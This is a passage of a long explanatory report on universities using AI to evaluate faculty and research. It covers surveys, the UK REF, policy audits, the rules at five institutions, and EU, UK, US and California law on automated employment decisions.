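A quarter of respondents used AI for service, administrative and teaching tasks, and some of them had used it to write letters of recommendation or to review grant applications and manuscripts. The findings include no figure for AI in tenure or promotion decisions, but a professor who uses AI to review a manuscript for a journal could easily use it to review a tenure file.

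Faculty may also use AI without knowing it. Only 15% said their institution required them to use AI, but nearly 81% had to use systems such as the course management platform Canvas, and some of these systems include predictive analytics. A survey that asked professors whether AI was used in their own reviews would therefore get unreliable answers.

The AAUP chose whom to invite at random, but 90% of those people did not reply. Of the roughly 500 who did, 71%, or about 355 people, said administrators were in charge. Depending on how the non-respondents would have answered, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. It is probably much closer to 71% than to either extreme, but the usual margin of error for 500 random answers, about four points, greatly understates the uncertainty. Members with a grievance about campus technology had more reason to reply, and people who join a faculty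 association may care more than their colleagues about who makes decisions. The AAUP cautions that the results may not represent its members.

Some of the survey figures also need careful reading. The AAUP reports in one passage that 40% of respondents thought AI had made academic freedom at least somewhat worse, and in another that 20% thought AI had led to worse outcomes. The lower figure may count only the stronger answers.

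More than 200 part-time and full-time faculty responded to a second AAUP survey in April 2026. Whitford (2026) reported in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* that few had embraced AI enthusiastically and many used it reluctantly, because their institutions had cut teaching assistants, graders and office staff. The survey was qualitative and its sample doesn't represent all members, so it is better evidence of why people use AI than of how many do. A university that adds post-tenure reviews without giving committees more time should expect some committee members to turn to AI as well.

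The University of California (UC) surveyed its employees in 2025, and the response rate was even lower, at 6.85%. About 3,600 of the roughly 6,000 replies came from academic faculty. The analysts classed 89% of UC faculty as "AI-engaged advocates". A faculty group rejected that label in the UC Academic Senate's *Report of the Academic Senate Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), because a professor can be excited about AI in her research and worried about it in her teaching. Neither the UC figure nor the AAUP's measures what faculty think of using AI to evaluate their work, though an administrator who wants to buy a tool for this could cite the first and an opponent could cite the second.

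### AI scoring in British universities

The clearest evidence that universities already score research with generative AI comes from the UK. *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025), by Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol and three colleagues, examines preparations for REF 2029 at 16 universities. Research England, a public funding body, commissioned the report. The researchers interviewed 16 pro vice-chancellors, who are senior university managers, and surveyed nearly 400 academics and professional services staff. They also held focus groups with staff who had REF duties, according to the University of Bristol's *REF-AI project*.

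Practice varied widely, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector assess*. Some universities used AI to gather evidence of their research's impact and to help write it up. Others were building their own tools or using generative AI to review, assess and score research. Speaking of REF work in general, Watermeyer said that universities were using these tools widely but "quietly". Bristol's summary does not give the number of universities that scored outputs or the effect of those scores on which outputs they chose, so the study does not establish that AI scoring is common.

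Between 54% and 75% of survey respondents strongly opposed each use of AI they were asked about. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) reports that two-thirds strongly disagreed with universities using AI to support their internal assessment of outputs, and three-quarters strongly disagreed with REF panels using it to assess outputs. The figure for panels assessing impact case studies was 86%, but this appears to include people who disagreed only mildly, so it does not show that this use was the least popular. The most popular use, helping universities develop impact case studies, had the support of 23%.

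These percentages depend on who answered. Opposition was concentrated in the arts, humanities and social sciences and among people who did not use AI, while professional services staff tended to be much more enthusiastic. If 80% of academics and 40% of professional staff opposed AI scoring, overall opposition would be 70% in a survey where three-quarters of respondents were academics and 60% in one split evenly between the groups. One reader of Times Higher Education asked how the researchers had selected the 400 and suspected that people already involved in the REF had an interest in keeping it as it was. Another reader thought respondents might have answered differently if savings from AI could protect their jobs.

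Some non-users may distrust AI because they have never tried it, while others may have avoided it because they already distrusted it. Training would probably help only the first group.

In *Pause for REFlection*, published on the website of the higher education think tank HEPI, Watermeyer and his colleagues reported broad consensus that AI would become more involved in the REF. This is consistent with the survey, since people can expect something they oppose. One reason to expect it is that REF 2021 cost an estimated £471 million, about £3 million for each university that took part. Staff at newer universities, which have less money for REF work, tended to be more enthusiastic about AI. But most interviewees feared that poorer universities would fall behind if each university had to find its own tool. The researchers recommended a shared national platform and a published AI policy at every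 university.

### An audit of 79 American universities

Published policies are easier to check than actual practice. For *The Due Process Deficit*, Teleki, Choi and colleagues audited the public AI documents of 79 US universities in December 2025. They deliberately selected research universities and teaching colleges from every region, so the averages do not represent US universities as a whole.

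The audit had 11 items in four groups: clear policies, support for faculty, feedback, and the use of AI detectors on student work. The items included whether the university had a faculty committee on AI policy and whether it published a log of policy changes. Three paid online workers rated each university, using only links the researchers had collected and spending at most five minutes on each item. A clear statement earned one point, and a partial statement earned half a point. A university's main index is the average of its 33 ratings, multiplied by 100.

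Scores ranged from 27.27 to 81.82. The University of New Hampshire scored highest, with the equivalent of 27 out of 33 points, but none of the items concerned how it evaluates faculty. A university that lacked only a student committee and a log of policy changes could earn the same score.

Universities of every type and size scored better on drafting rules and guiding faculty than on feedback and detectors. They often mentioned detectors without explaining how to interpret the results or what an accused student could do about an error. Teleki and colleagues also found that strength in AI research was only weakly related to the scores. A university with a famous computer science department may therefore be no better prepared than others to govern an evaluation tool.

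The audit provides less information about redress for faculty. Its only item on how a university makes decisions about individuals was whether student misconduct cases require human review. Tenure procedures usually include appeals that predate AI, so a professor may have an option that the audit did not cover, but an appeal might not let her see and dispute an AI score.

Public documents can also understate what a university does. Teleki and colleagues call their index a lower bound because it leaves out informal practice and password-protected pages. *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), from the UK's research integrity committee (UK CORI), covers public documents at 44 universities and 23 other research organizations. It likewise cautions that a university without published guidance may still have an internal policy.

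Rating universities by their documents can also overstate their oversight, because a committee listed on a website earns credit whether or not anyone consults it. Texas A&M University ranked 14th in the American audit, but Martin Peterson, a philosopher there, complained that nobody had asked the university's AI council about the university system's AI course searches. Two doctoral students who re-rated ten universities also gave scores about 0.10 lower than the paid workers did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

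The individual ranks are not very reliable, because the raters' agreement on single items was 0.26 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Teleki and colleagues treat this as evidence that the documents are unclear to outsiders. That is probably part of it, but hurried raters would also disagree about a clear document.

The researchers also had an LLM carry out the same audit, and the results resembled those of the tests on journal articles. The LLM's rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.55 to 0.61 but differed from them by 15 to 17 places on average. It ranked Notre Dame 77th, while people had ranked it 5th. Some of that gap must come from the unreliable human ratings, but a difference of 72 places would be hard to explain to the university.

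### The rules at five institutions

Some universities have written rules that apply directly to faculty evaluation or REF scoring. The following five are examples, not a sample.

Texas Tech University's *AI in Grading & Evaluations* (2026) does not approve generative AI for evaluating the performance of faculty and staff. The provost's office cited the importance of the supervisor's own judgment and voice, and the risks of bias and weaker accountability. The rule covers only generative AI, so it would not clearly apply to a dashboard that counts citations.

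The University of Iowa's *Guidelines for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Faculty Reviews* let reviewers use AI to summarize, organize and revise but reserve comprehension, evaluation and judgment for faculty members. Departments may vote on whether to use AI, since fields differ.

The *FPC AI Policy* (2026) of Dickinson College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, asked for a moratorium on AI use. The moratorium applies to everyone who writes a review document: candidates, department colleagues, outside experts and the college's personnel committee. In June, a month after the announcement, the committee allowed candidates to use AI to find patterns in their own student feedback forms, as long as they still read the forms in full.

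The two British examples concern the REF. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI to assist preparations but not to make decisions. The London School of Economics' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* allows it in early work such as finding eligible outputs and drafting case studies, and has the most detailed rules on record-keeping.

| | Permitted | Banned | Data | Disclosure | Who is responsible |
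|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Tech University | No use in performance evaluation | Evaluating faculty or staff with generative AI | No separate rule for evaluations | No rule | The supervisor, whose judgment the evaluation relies on |
| University of Iowa | Brainstorming, summarizing, organizing, revising | Leaving evaluation, judgment or final approval to AI | Only the university's versions of Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Edu | No rule | Reviewers, for everything in the review |
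| Dickinson College | Candidates may look for patterns in their own student feedback | Writing review documents or assessing colleagues with generative AI | Committees may not upload candidates' materials to LLMs | Personnel committee would disclose any future use of its own | Faculty, for errors that their AI use causes |
| University of Liverpool | Modelling submissions, matching reviewers, analysing citations, editing | Decisions on research quality, selection or submission | University policies apply | No specific rule | The REF groups that make each decision |
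| LSE | Finding outputs, drafting, administrative tasks | Using AI material without substantial human work on it | Approved platforms for confidential or unpublished work | Log of tools, prompts and checks; citation in REF documents where appropriate | A planned risk assessment will set this out |

The table gives the rules as they stood at various dates between December 2025 and July 2026, and any of them may have changed since. Texas Tech's rule applies only until the university publishes broader guidelines. Iowa reviews its guidelines every year, and Dickinson expects to keep developing its policy for several years. Liverpool wrote its rule before the final REF guidance came out and told staff to follow that guidance too.

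Differences between university policies can affect a single tenure case. A professor at Iowa could ask ChatGPT Edu to find themes across a colleague's articles when reviewing that colleague for her own university. She could not do the same when writing an outside letter for a tenure candidate at Dickinson, which prohibits outside reviewers from using an LLM to summarize or evaluate a candidate's work.

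### A ban or permitted assistance

Only some of the arguments for a ban depend on how good the tools are. Texas Tech's concern about bias would weaken if a tool passed a convincing test. So would Dickinson's concern about confidentiality, which rests partly on the lack of established practices for protecting data. But Dickinson also values reviews because colleagues pay attention to each other's teaching and research and sometimes find chances to mentor or work together, benefits that even a perfectly accurate summary would not provide.

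Dickinson would rather candidates submit "a clunky document" as their own statement than a smooth one that hides problems worth discussing. This is persuasive for a small college where the committee talks with candidates. But it is harder on candidates who write in a second language, because a less generous reader may mistake their clunky sentences for weak thinking. Dickinson's committee heard from faculty who use AI to refine their prose for this reason when they publish.

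The main practical objection to a ban is that people will ignore it, as many reviewers did in the ICML trial. Dickinson expects its rule to reduce AI use but does not expect to detect every violation. Someone who secretly breaks a ban may also put a confidential file into an unprotected personal chatbot account, whereas Iowa's reviewers have two secure tools. Allowing some AI use does not ensure compliance either, since ICML's reviewers also broke the permissive policy.

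A total ban is also difficult to define. The UC workgroup considers yes-or-no rules for students largely infeasible because LLMs are now part of word processors, search engines and course software. A reviewer who accepts a rewritten sentence from her word processor has arguably used generative AI to produce a review document. A committee probably wouldn't object to that, but it would have trouble writing a rule that allows the rewrite and forbids a summary.

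### Where summarizing becomes judging

Universities that permit AI assistance have to separate it from judgment, which is hard because a summary already reflects choices about what matters. Suppose 200 students comment on a course. Most praise it, and 50 complain that the instructor returned work late. An LLM could write "Students praised the course, though some mentioned late feedback" or "Students raised concerns about late feedback, though many praised the course." Both are accurate, but a committee that reads only the summary would probably think better of the first instructor than of the second.

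Iowa reserves comprehension for faculty, but its examples of permitted AI use include finding themes and patterns across several works of scholarship. Deciding what connects five articles is a large part of understanding them, so this use comes close to the work Iowa reserves for faculty. A reviewer who takes the themes from an LLM may never notice the article that doesn't fit, which might be the candidate's most original.

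Iowa also lets reviewers turn a list of their own observations into prose. This seems safer because the reviewer has already formed a view, but an LLM could still turn "careful archival work; main claim not proven" into "careful archival work in support of an ambitious claim". A dean who reads the letter would then not know that the reviewer found the main claim unproven. The reviewer can catch this change in a minute by comparing the draft with her notes.

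Liverpool's permission to model final submissions raises a similar problem. Suppose a department must choose 50 outputs from 60, and software proposes the combination with the highest predicted result. The software is only doing arithmetic if colleagues supplied all the scores, but if an LLM supplied some of them, the proposal contains AI judgments of quality, and a busy REF group that approves the list has made the decision only formally. Liverpool's rule leaves all decisions on quality to the groups, so it should exclude AI scores from the model, but a group would have to ask where the scores came from to know whether any were AI-generated.

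University rules and professional recommendations can be ambiguous about how much AI use they allow. Iowa's guidelines say that evaluation must remain "the responsibility of faculty members", which could mean that faculty must do the evaluating themselves or only that they must answer for the result, even if an AI tool produced the first draft. The AAUP recommends that decisions on hiring, tenure, promotion or termination not rely "primarily or exclusively" on AI, which leaves room for a minor role. But it also says, in the same list, that information from these technologies cannot be "the basis" for such decisions, which could rule out a minor role too.

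Dickinson's June amendment avoids much of this by setting a condition on the person using AI instead of on the task. Candidates may use AI to look for patterns if they also read every form, so they can tell when it reports a pattern that isn't there. A university could similarly allow AI summaries only for reviewers who have read the originals. This would save less time, and compliance would be hard to verify. But reviewers could tell whether they had followed the rule, which is not always true of a rule against letting AI "judge".

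### The University of California's proposals

The UC workgroup tried to accommodate both positions. Each campus would set a common framework, and departments would write their own rules within it, which could range from allowing full use of AI to prohibiting it. For personnel review, the workgroup wants departments to define legitimate uses of AI in their field's research, so that a committee does not punish a candidate for a method her discipline accepts.

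The workgroup also recommends that faculty be told whether anyone uses AI to prepare their review files, and whether and how the administration uses it in the personnel process. None of the five sets of rules in the table guarantees a candidate both pieces of information. The workgroup admits that the limits of useful disclosure are unclear. It asks whether readers would trust its report more if they knew that AI had summarized the group's meetings, or that some of its web searches had returned AI overviews.

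The workgroup found that UC had so far done little about AI in personnel review. The Academic Council, the senate's executive body, unanimously endorsed the workgroup's report in December 2025 but sent it out as a framework for discussion, not as binding policy. A UC professor therefore can't rely on the report's proposals in a grievance unless her campus has adopted them.

### The REF 2029 rules

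British universities also have to follow national rules when they choose research for the REF. On 11 November 2026, REF 2029 (2026) announced the final versions of *Guidance on Submission*, for universities, and *Panel criteria and working methods*, for assessors. Universities must submit by November 2028. Neither document has a numbered section devoted to AI, so the section titles alone do not show what is allowed. A university that wants to score outputs with an LLM needs to check Section 8 of the guidance, on codes of practice. The corresponding sections for assessors are Sections 9 and 10 of the panel criteria, on procedures and working methods.

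An earlier version of the code-of-practice guidance, which REF 2029 (2025) updated in January 2026, requires fair and transparent procedures for selecting outputs but does not prescribe a method. Universities should also explain whether and how they use quantitative indicators in their decisions. A department can use an average LLM score to rank articles, so a university could reasonably treat the score as such an indicator and describe it in its code. Another university might argue that the term refers to citation counts and similar measures.

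Universities had to submit their codes by May 2026, and the funding bodies planned to finish approving them by the end of August, before the final guidance appeared. A university that starts AI scoring now may be working under a code that describes only human reviewers. The funding bodies also planned a complaints process, with the power to correct submissions, for people who believe a university has broken its code. A professor whose article was left out because of an undisclosed AI ranking might have grounds to complain.

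The funders seem cautious about the national panels using AI. In Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), published three weeks after the final guidance, a Research England official warned that the "social acceptability" of AI tools in the next REF would be a large challenge. The opposition in Watermeyer's survey supports that view and suggests that a university can't count on national assessors to make AI scores acceptable before it uses them on its own staff.

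### Rules that require testing

None of the five institutions' rules requires anyone to validate a tool before using it. Texas Tech has less need for this requirement while it approves no generative AI for performance evaluation. Iowa chose its two approved tools because they protect restricted data, which is a good reason to trust them with a confidential file but not evidence that they summarize it accurately.

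LSE uses the word "validation" for its requirement that staff check every AI-assisted output for false facts, invented references and departures from REF guidance. These checks can catch an error in one document, but not a bias that appears only across many. Someone could later look for such a bias by comparing the prompts and outputs in LSE's log, but the rules do not require anyone to do so.

The AAUP recommends that an elected committee of faculty, staff and students press for an assessment of each educational technology before the university buys it, and that universities test electronic monitoring systems for bias before using them. The UC workgroup goes further for student admissions, recommending that faculty committees approve new AI tools in advance and that universities vet them thoroughly for bias and keep them auditable. For faculty review files, it recommends only disclosure.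 A campus could therefore follow the workgroup's recommendations and still use an untested tool to evaluate professors, as long as it told them.

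## What the law requires of a university

Most laws that apply to an evaluation tool cover who must be told about it, who can overrule it and whether it disadvantages a protected group. Like most university policies, they do not require a university to show that the tool measures quality before using it. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring vendors to test their products, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027.

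The rules depend on where the university is, whether it is public or private, and what it uses the tool to decide. A US university might face almost no regulation when it uses a tool to inform a promotion decision, but have several legal duties when it uses the same tool to inform a dismissal.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended for decisions about promotion or termination, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behavior. This entry on employment covers all employers, including public and private universities. A separate entry on education concerns students, such as their admission and grading.

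The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. The Act exempts a system that does not materially influence decisions, such as one that only performs a preparatory task. The vendor of a tool that summarizes dossiers might claim this exemption, but systems that profile people do not qualify. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work, so a tool that reads a professor's record and scores it would almost certainly count. A tool that scores anonymous articles is a harder case, because the score may not evaluate the author until the university adds it to the author's file.

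Before using a high-risk system, a university, as its deployer, has to tell the affected staff and their representatives. It must also:

- follow the vendor's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk
- keep the logs that the system generates, where the university controls them, for at least six months
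- tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them

A tenure dispute can easily last longer than six months, so a university should keep the logs until the last appeal is over.

The vendor has to manage risks, document the system and test it against its intended purpose. These tests would help a university, but they may not show how well the tool evaluates that university's own faculty. A tool could perform well across a vendor's sample of European researchers and still underrate the historians at one university.

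A university that uses an ordinary chatbot to evaluate faculty could take on the vendor's duties as well as its own. Under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The original company must normally help by supplying documentation and technical access. But under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A dean who builds a promotion tool from a chatbot could therefore make the university responsible for technical documents it cannot produce.

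#### The fundamental-rights assessment

Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The Act's preamble gives education as an example of a public service, so the duty probably applies to most private universities too.

The assessment describes how the university will use the system and how often, whom it will affect and what harm it could do to them. It also sets out who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The university then notifies the national regulator of the results. For a promotion tool, a serious assessment would have to consider the topic and style biases that researchers have found in LLM scores. But the Act does not set a minimum level of accuracy, and a university could complete every section of the assessment without testing the tool on its own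 faculty.

The 2026 amendments reduce the paperwork. A university can refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them, and the EU's AI Office will supply a template questionnaire.

The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. A university may need data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive matters to find out whether a tool scores some groups lower, but European law tightly restricts the use of such data. A new article lets deployers use it when strictly necessary for detecting bias, though it does not oblige them to look for bias. The conditions for using the data include strict access controls and eventual deletion.

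#### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk employment tools were due to start on August 2, 2026. The amending regulation, in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

A system already in use before that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, however, vendors and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design stays the same. A private university could therefore buy a tool in 2026 and avoid these duties until its design changes significantly. That may not be long for an LLM tool, since vendors often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could well count as a significant change.

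It is less certain when the right to an explanation took effect. When a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, the Act entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the postponement applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies employment tools as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a university could answer a professor's request by arguing that no such tool is legally high-risk yet. Until a court or regulator settles this, the professor would do better to rely on data protection law.

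Two other duties already apply. Universities must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems, although the 2026 amendments make clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tool that rated lecturers' enthusiasm from their faces and voices would be illegal.

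### European data protection and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to universities in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal has such effects, and denial of promotion probably does too.

The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A university would struggle to use them. Committees have long decided promotions without software, so automation is hardly necessary, and an employee who fears for her job can't easily refuse. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

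In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder to argue that a university avoids Article 22 by having a committee sign off on each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decision itself, because the lender chose whether to make the loan.

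The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that borrowers would lose protection if only the lender's final step counted. The agency would not have to give them an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how it was calculated.

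A professor could be in the same position as the loan applicant in the SCHUFA case if her dean relied on a vendor's score that neither she nor the dean could explain. SCHUFA was an independent company that controlled its own data. A vendor that processes dossiers on a university's instructions usually has a different legal role, and the university would normally be responsible for the automated decision.

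The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Professionals in the European Commission's hiring experiment followed the AI only slightly more often than chance, which is probably not strong reliance. If a committee rejects 49 of the 50 candidates who score below a cut-off, its claim to have judged each case independently will be hard to believe. But agreement alone can't show whether the committee relied strongly on the score, so the university also needs records of what the members thought before they saw it.

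In 2025 the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances insufficient. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

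By analogy, a professor might learn that two more articles in the past five years would have raised her rating. She could then check, without the vendor's code, whether the tool had missed two articles she had published.

A university will usually need to complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts using a scoring tool. The GDPR requires one when systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people leads to significant decisions about them. This requirement already applies, unlike the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

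### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A university can now make significant decisions about people by purely automated means in most circumstances, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

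The old, stricter rules still largely apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or union membership. A candidate's promotion file might, for example, mention an illness to explain two years without publications. If the tool processed that passage, the stricter rules could apply to the whole decision.

Under the new provisions, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, a university has to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. A pro vice-chancellor who approves a ranked list in five minutes may therefore not be meaningfully involved. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice gave it after the UK had left the EU.

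The rule covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. An LLM score that keeps one article out of the REF would usually not have such an effect on its author, but the same score probably would if her department later used it to deny her a promotion.

### Discrimination law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers public and private universities with at least 15 employees. It forbids them to treat staff differently because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also restricts practices that look neutral but exclude one group much more often than others, an effect known as disparate impact. Title VII applies to AI tools as it does to any other method of selection.

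The law does not require a university to test a tool before using it. But if a professor shows that the tool has a disparate impact, the university must prove that using it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The professor can still win by showing that the university refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparate impact. A university that never validated its tool would have little evidence in its defense.

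#### The four-fifths comparison

In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines with a simple check for disparate impact. An employer divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below four-fifths, or 0.80, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a university starts using AI scores in promotion decisions and promotes 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. This is below 0.80, so the university should investigate.

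The ratio does not prove discrimination, partly because it does not account for the size of the groups. If women and men at this university had the same chance of promotion, a gap this large in either direction would still arise about 7% of the time. The gap is 1.8 standard deviations, and courts often look for about two. If the university had promoted 280 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be 5.7 standard deviations and would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

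Departments usually have far fewer cases. If a department promotes two of five women and three of five men, the ratio is 0.67, and promoting one more woman would raise it to 1.

The comparison can also miss a problem, especially where most candidates succeed. If a university gives tenure to 170 of 200 women and 190 of 200 men, the ratio of the two success rates is 0.89, which passes. Yet women are three times as likely as men to be turned down and lose their jobs (15% against 5%), a difference of 3.3 standard deviations.

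Even a gap too large to be chance may have a cause other than the tool. The women might have applied earlier in their careers or worked in fields with slower promotion, so a university should compare people of similar rank and field. It should also look at the tool's scores separately from the committee's decisions, because a committee that corrects for a biased tool can produce the same promotion rates as a fair tool would.

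That correction would not necessarily protect the university in court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test to screen candidates for supervisor posts. Black candidates passed much less often than white candidates, but the state promoted enough of those who passed that Black candidates had a higher overall promotion rate. The Supreme Court held that the higher overall rate was no defense to claims by the people the test had excluded. A university that uses AI to screen promotion files would likewise have to examine the screening step by itself.

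The university also cannot solve the problem by adding points to women's scores, because Title VII forbids employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. The university would have to change what the tool measures, use it differently or stop using it.

In April 2025, the president issued an executive order directing federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. Agencies can also revise or withdraw their guidelines, but neither step changes Title VII. Professors can still sue after filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

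### Due process and academic judgment

The Fourteenth Amendment's due process rules also bind public universities in the US, but they protect a job only if it counts as property, meaning the employee has a legitimate claim to keep it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that a professor on a one-year contract had no such claim when his university chose not to rehire him. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, decided the same day, it held that a professor without formal tenure could have such a claim if the college's rules and practices had effectively promised tenure.

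A tenured professor facing dismissal therefore has the strongest case. Under *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), she must have a chance to answer the evidence before she loses her job. If that evidence includes a score that nobody can check, she could cite the ruling against Houston's secret formula. An assistant professor denied tenure also loses her job, but she usually has no property right to it, so the same argument would probably fail. She would have to rely on discrimination law, her contract or the university's own procedures.

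The Constitution does not impose these duties on private universities, but many courts treat their faculty handbooks as contracts. If a handbook promises that colleagues will evaluate a candidate's research, she might argue that a department broke the promise by adopting an AI rating without reading her work.

Judges are normally reluctant to overrule academic decisions. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), which concerned a dismissed student, the Supreme Court wrote that judges should show great respect for the faculty's professional judgment. They may overrule a decision if it departs so far from academic norms that it shows those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". Replacing a committee's reading of a professor's work with an AI score could weaken the university's claim to that respect, because the committee would have exercised less judgment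 of its own.

A university also can't count on keeping the score secret. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to recognize a special privilege for confidential peer reviews and let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtain tenure files in a discrimination investigation. An AI assessment in such a file would be no better protected from disclosure.

### State laws on automated decisions

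Several states have added rules for software used in employment decisions, and most of these rules require notice or human review. New York City requires independent bias audits of some hiring and promotion tools, but none of the state rules below requires such an audit before use.

| Rule | Does it reach a university? | Trigger | Required before use | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | Public and private, with exemptions for some religious bodies | Software that makes or assists an employment decision | No specific test | October 1, 2025 |
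| California privacy regulations | For-profit universities of sufficient size | Software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Notice to those affected | January 1, 2027 |
| California Senate Bill 947 | Public and private employers of any size | Relying mainly on software to discipline or dismiss | None, but a person must corroborate the output before the decision | July 1, 2027 |
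| Illinois Human Rights Act | Public and private | AI used in decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or tenure | Notice to employees | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | No express exemption, but uncertain for public universities | Software that materially influences decisions on access to a job or on pay | Notice to those affected | January 1, 2027 |

#### California

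California's civil rights regulations apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (CDF Labor Law, 2026) notes that these regulations were in force before the state passed its newest law. Employers must keep the data from automated systems for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool, how recent and thorough the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results. A university therefore has a practical reason to test, and it takes a risk if it finds a problem and does nothing.

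The state's privacy regulations would give staff notice of significant automated decisions, access to information about them and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. But the underlying privacy law applies only to for-profit businesses. It doesn't cover public universities or nonprofit ones such as Stanford, though it could cover a large for-profit university.

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the output with other relevant information. CDF Labor Law lists work product, personnel files and peer reviews among the possible evidence. If the reviewer can't corroborate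 the output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

The employer must then give the employee written notice that it relied mainly on the system and that a person corroborated the result. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), she can also ask for a meaningful description of her data that the system used. That description might reveal that a book was missing from the data, but it would not necessarily explain why the software gave the rest of her work a low score.

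SB 947 covers much less of faculty evaluation than its nickname suggests. Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025 that would have covered hiring, evaluations and promotions, according to the National Law Review. A California dean could therefore deny a promotion mainly because of an AI score without triggering the new law, though discrimination law would still apply. The new law would cover a dismissal after a post-tenure review if the score were the main reason. It is less clear whether the law covers denial of tenure, which ends the job, because a university may describe it as a decision not to renew an appointment, and that might not count as termination.

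The words "primarily relies" also give employers some room, because a committee could call a score one factor among ten even if the other nine rarely changed the result. The SCHUFA case raised the same practical question, and the university would again need records of how the committee used the score.

According to CDF Labor Law, the penalty is only $500 for a violation, but the labor commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which would matter far more to a dismissed professor. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) adds that the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law. The law exempts some unionized employees if their contract expressly waives it and provides other protections. The University of California may dispute whether the law applies to it, because the state constitution gives the university considerable independence from the legislature.

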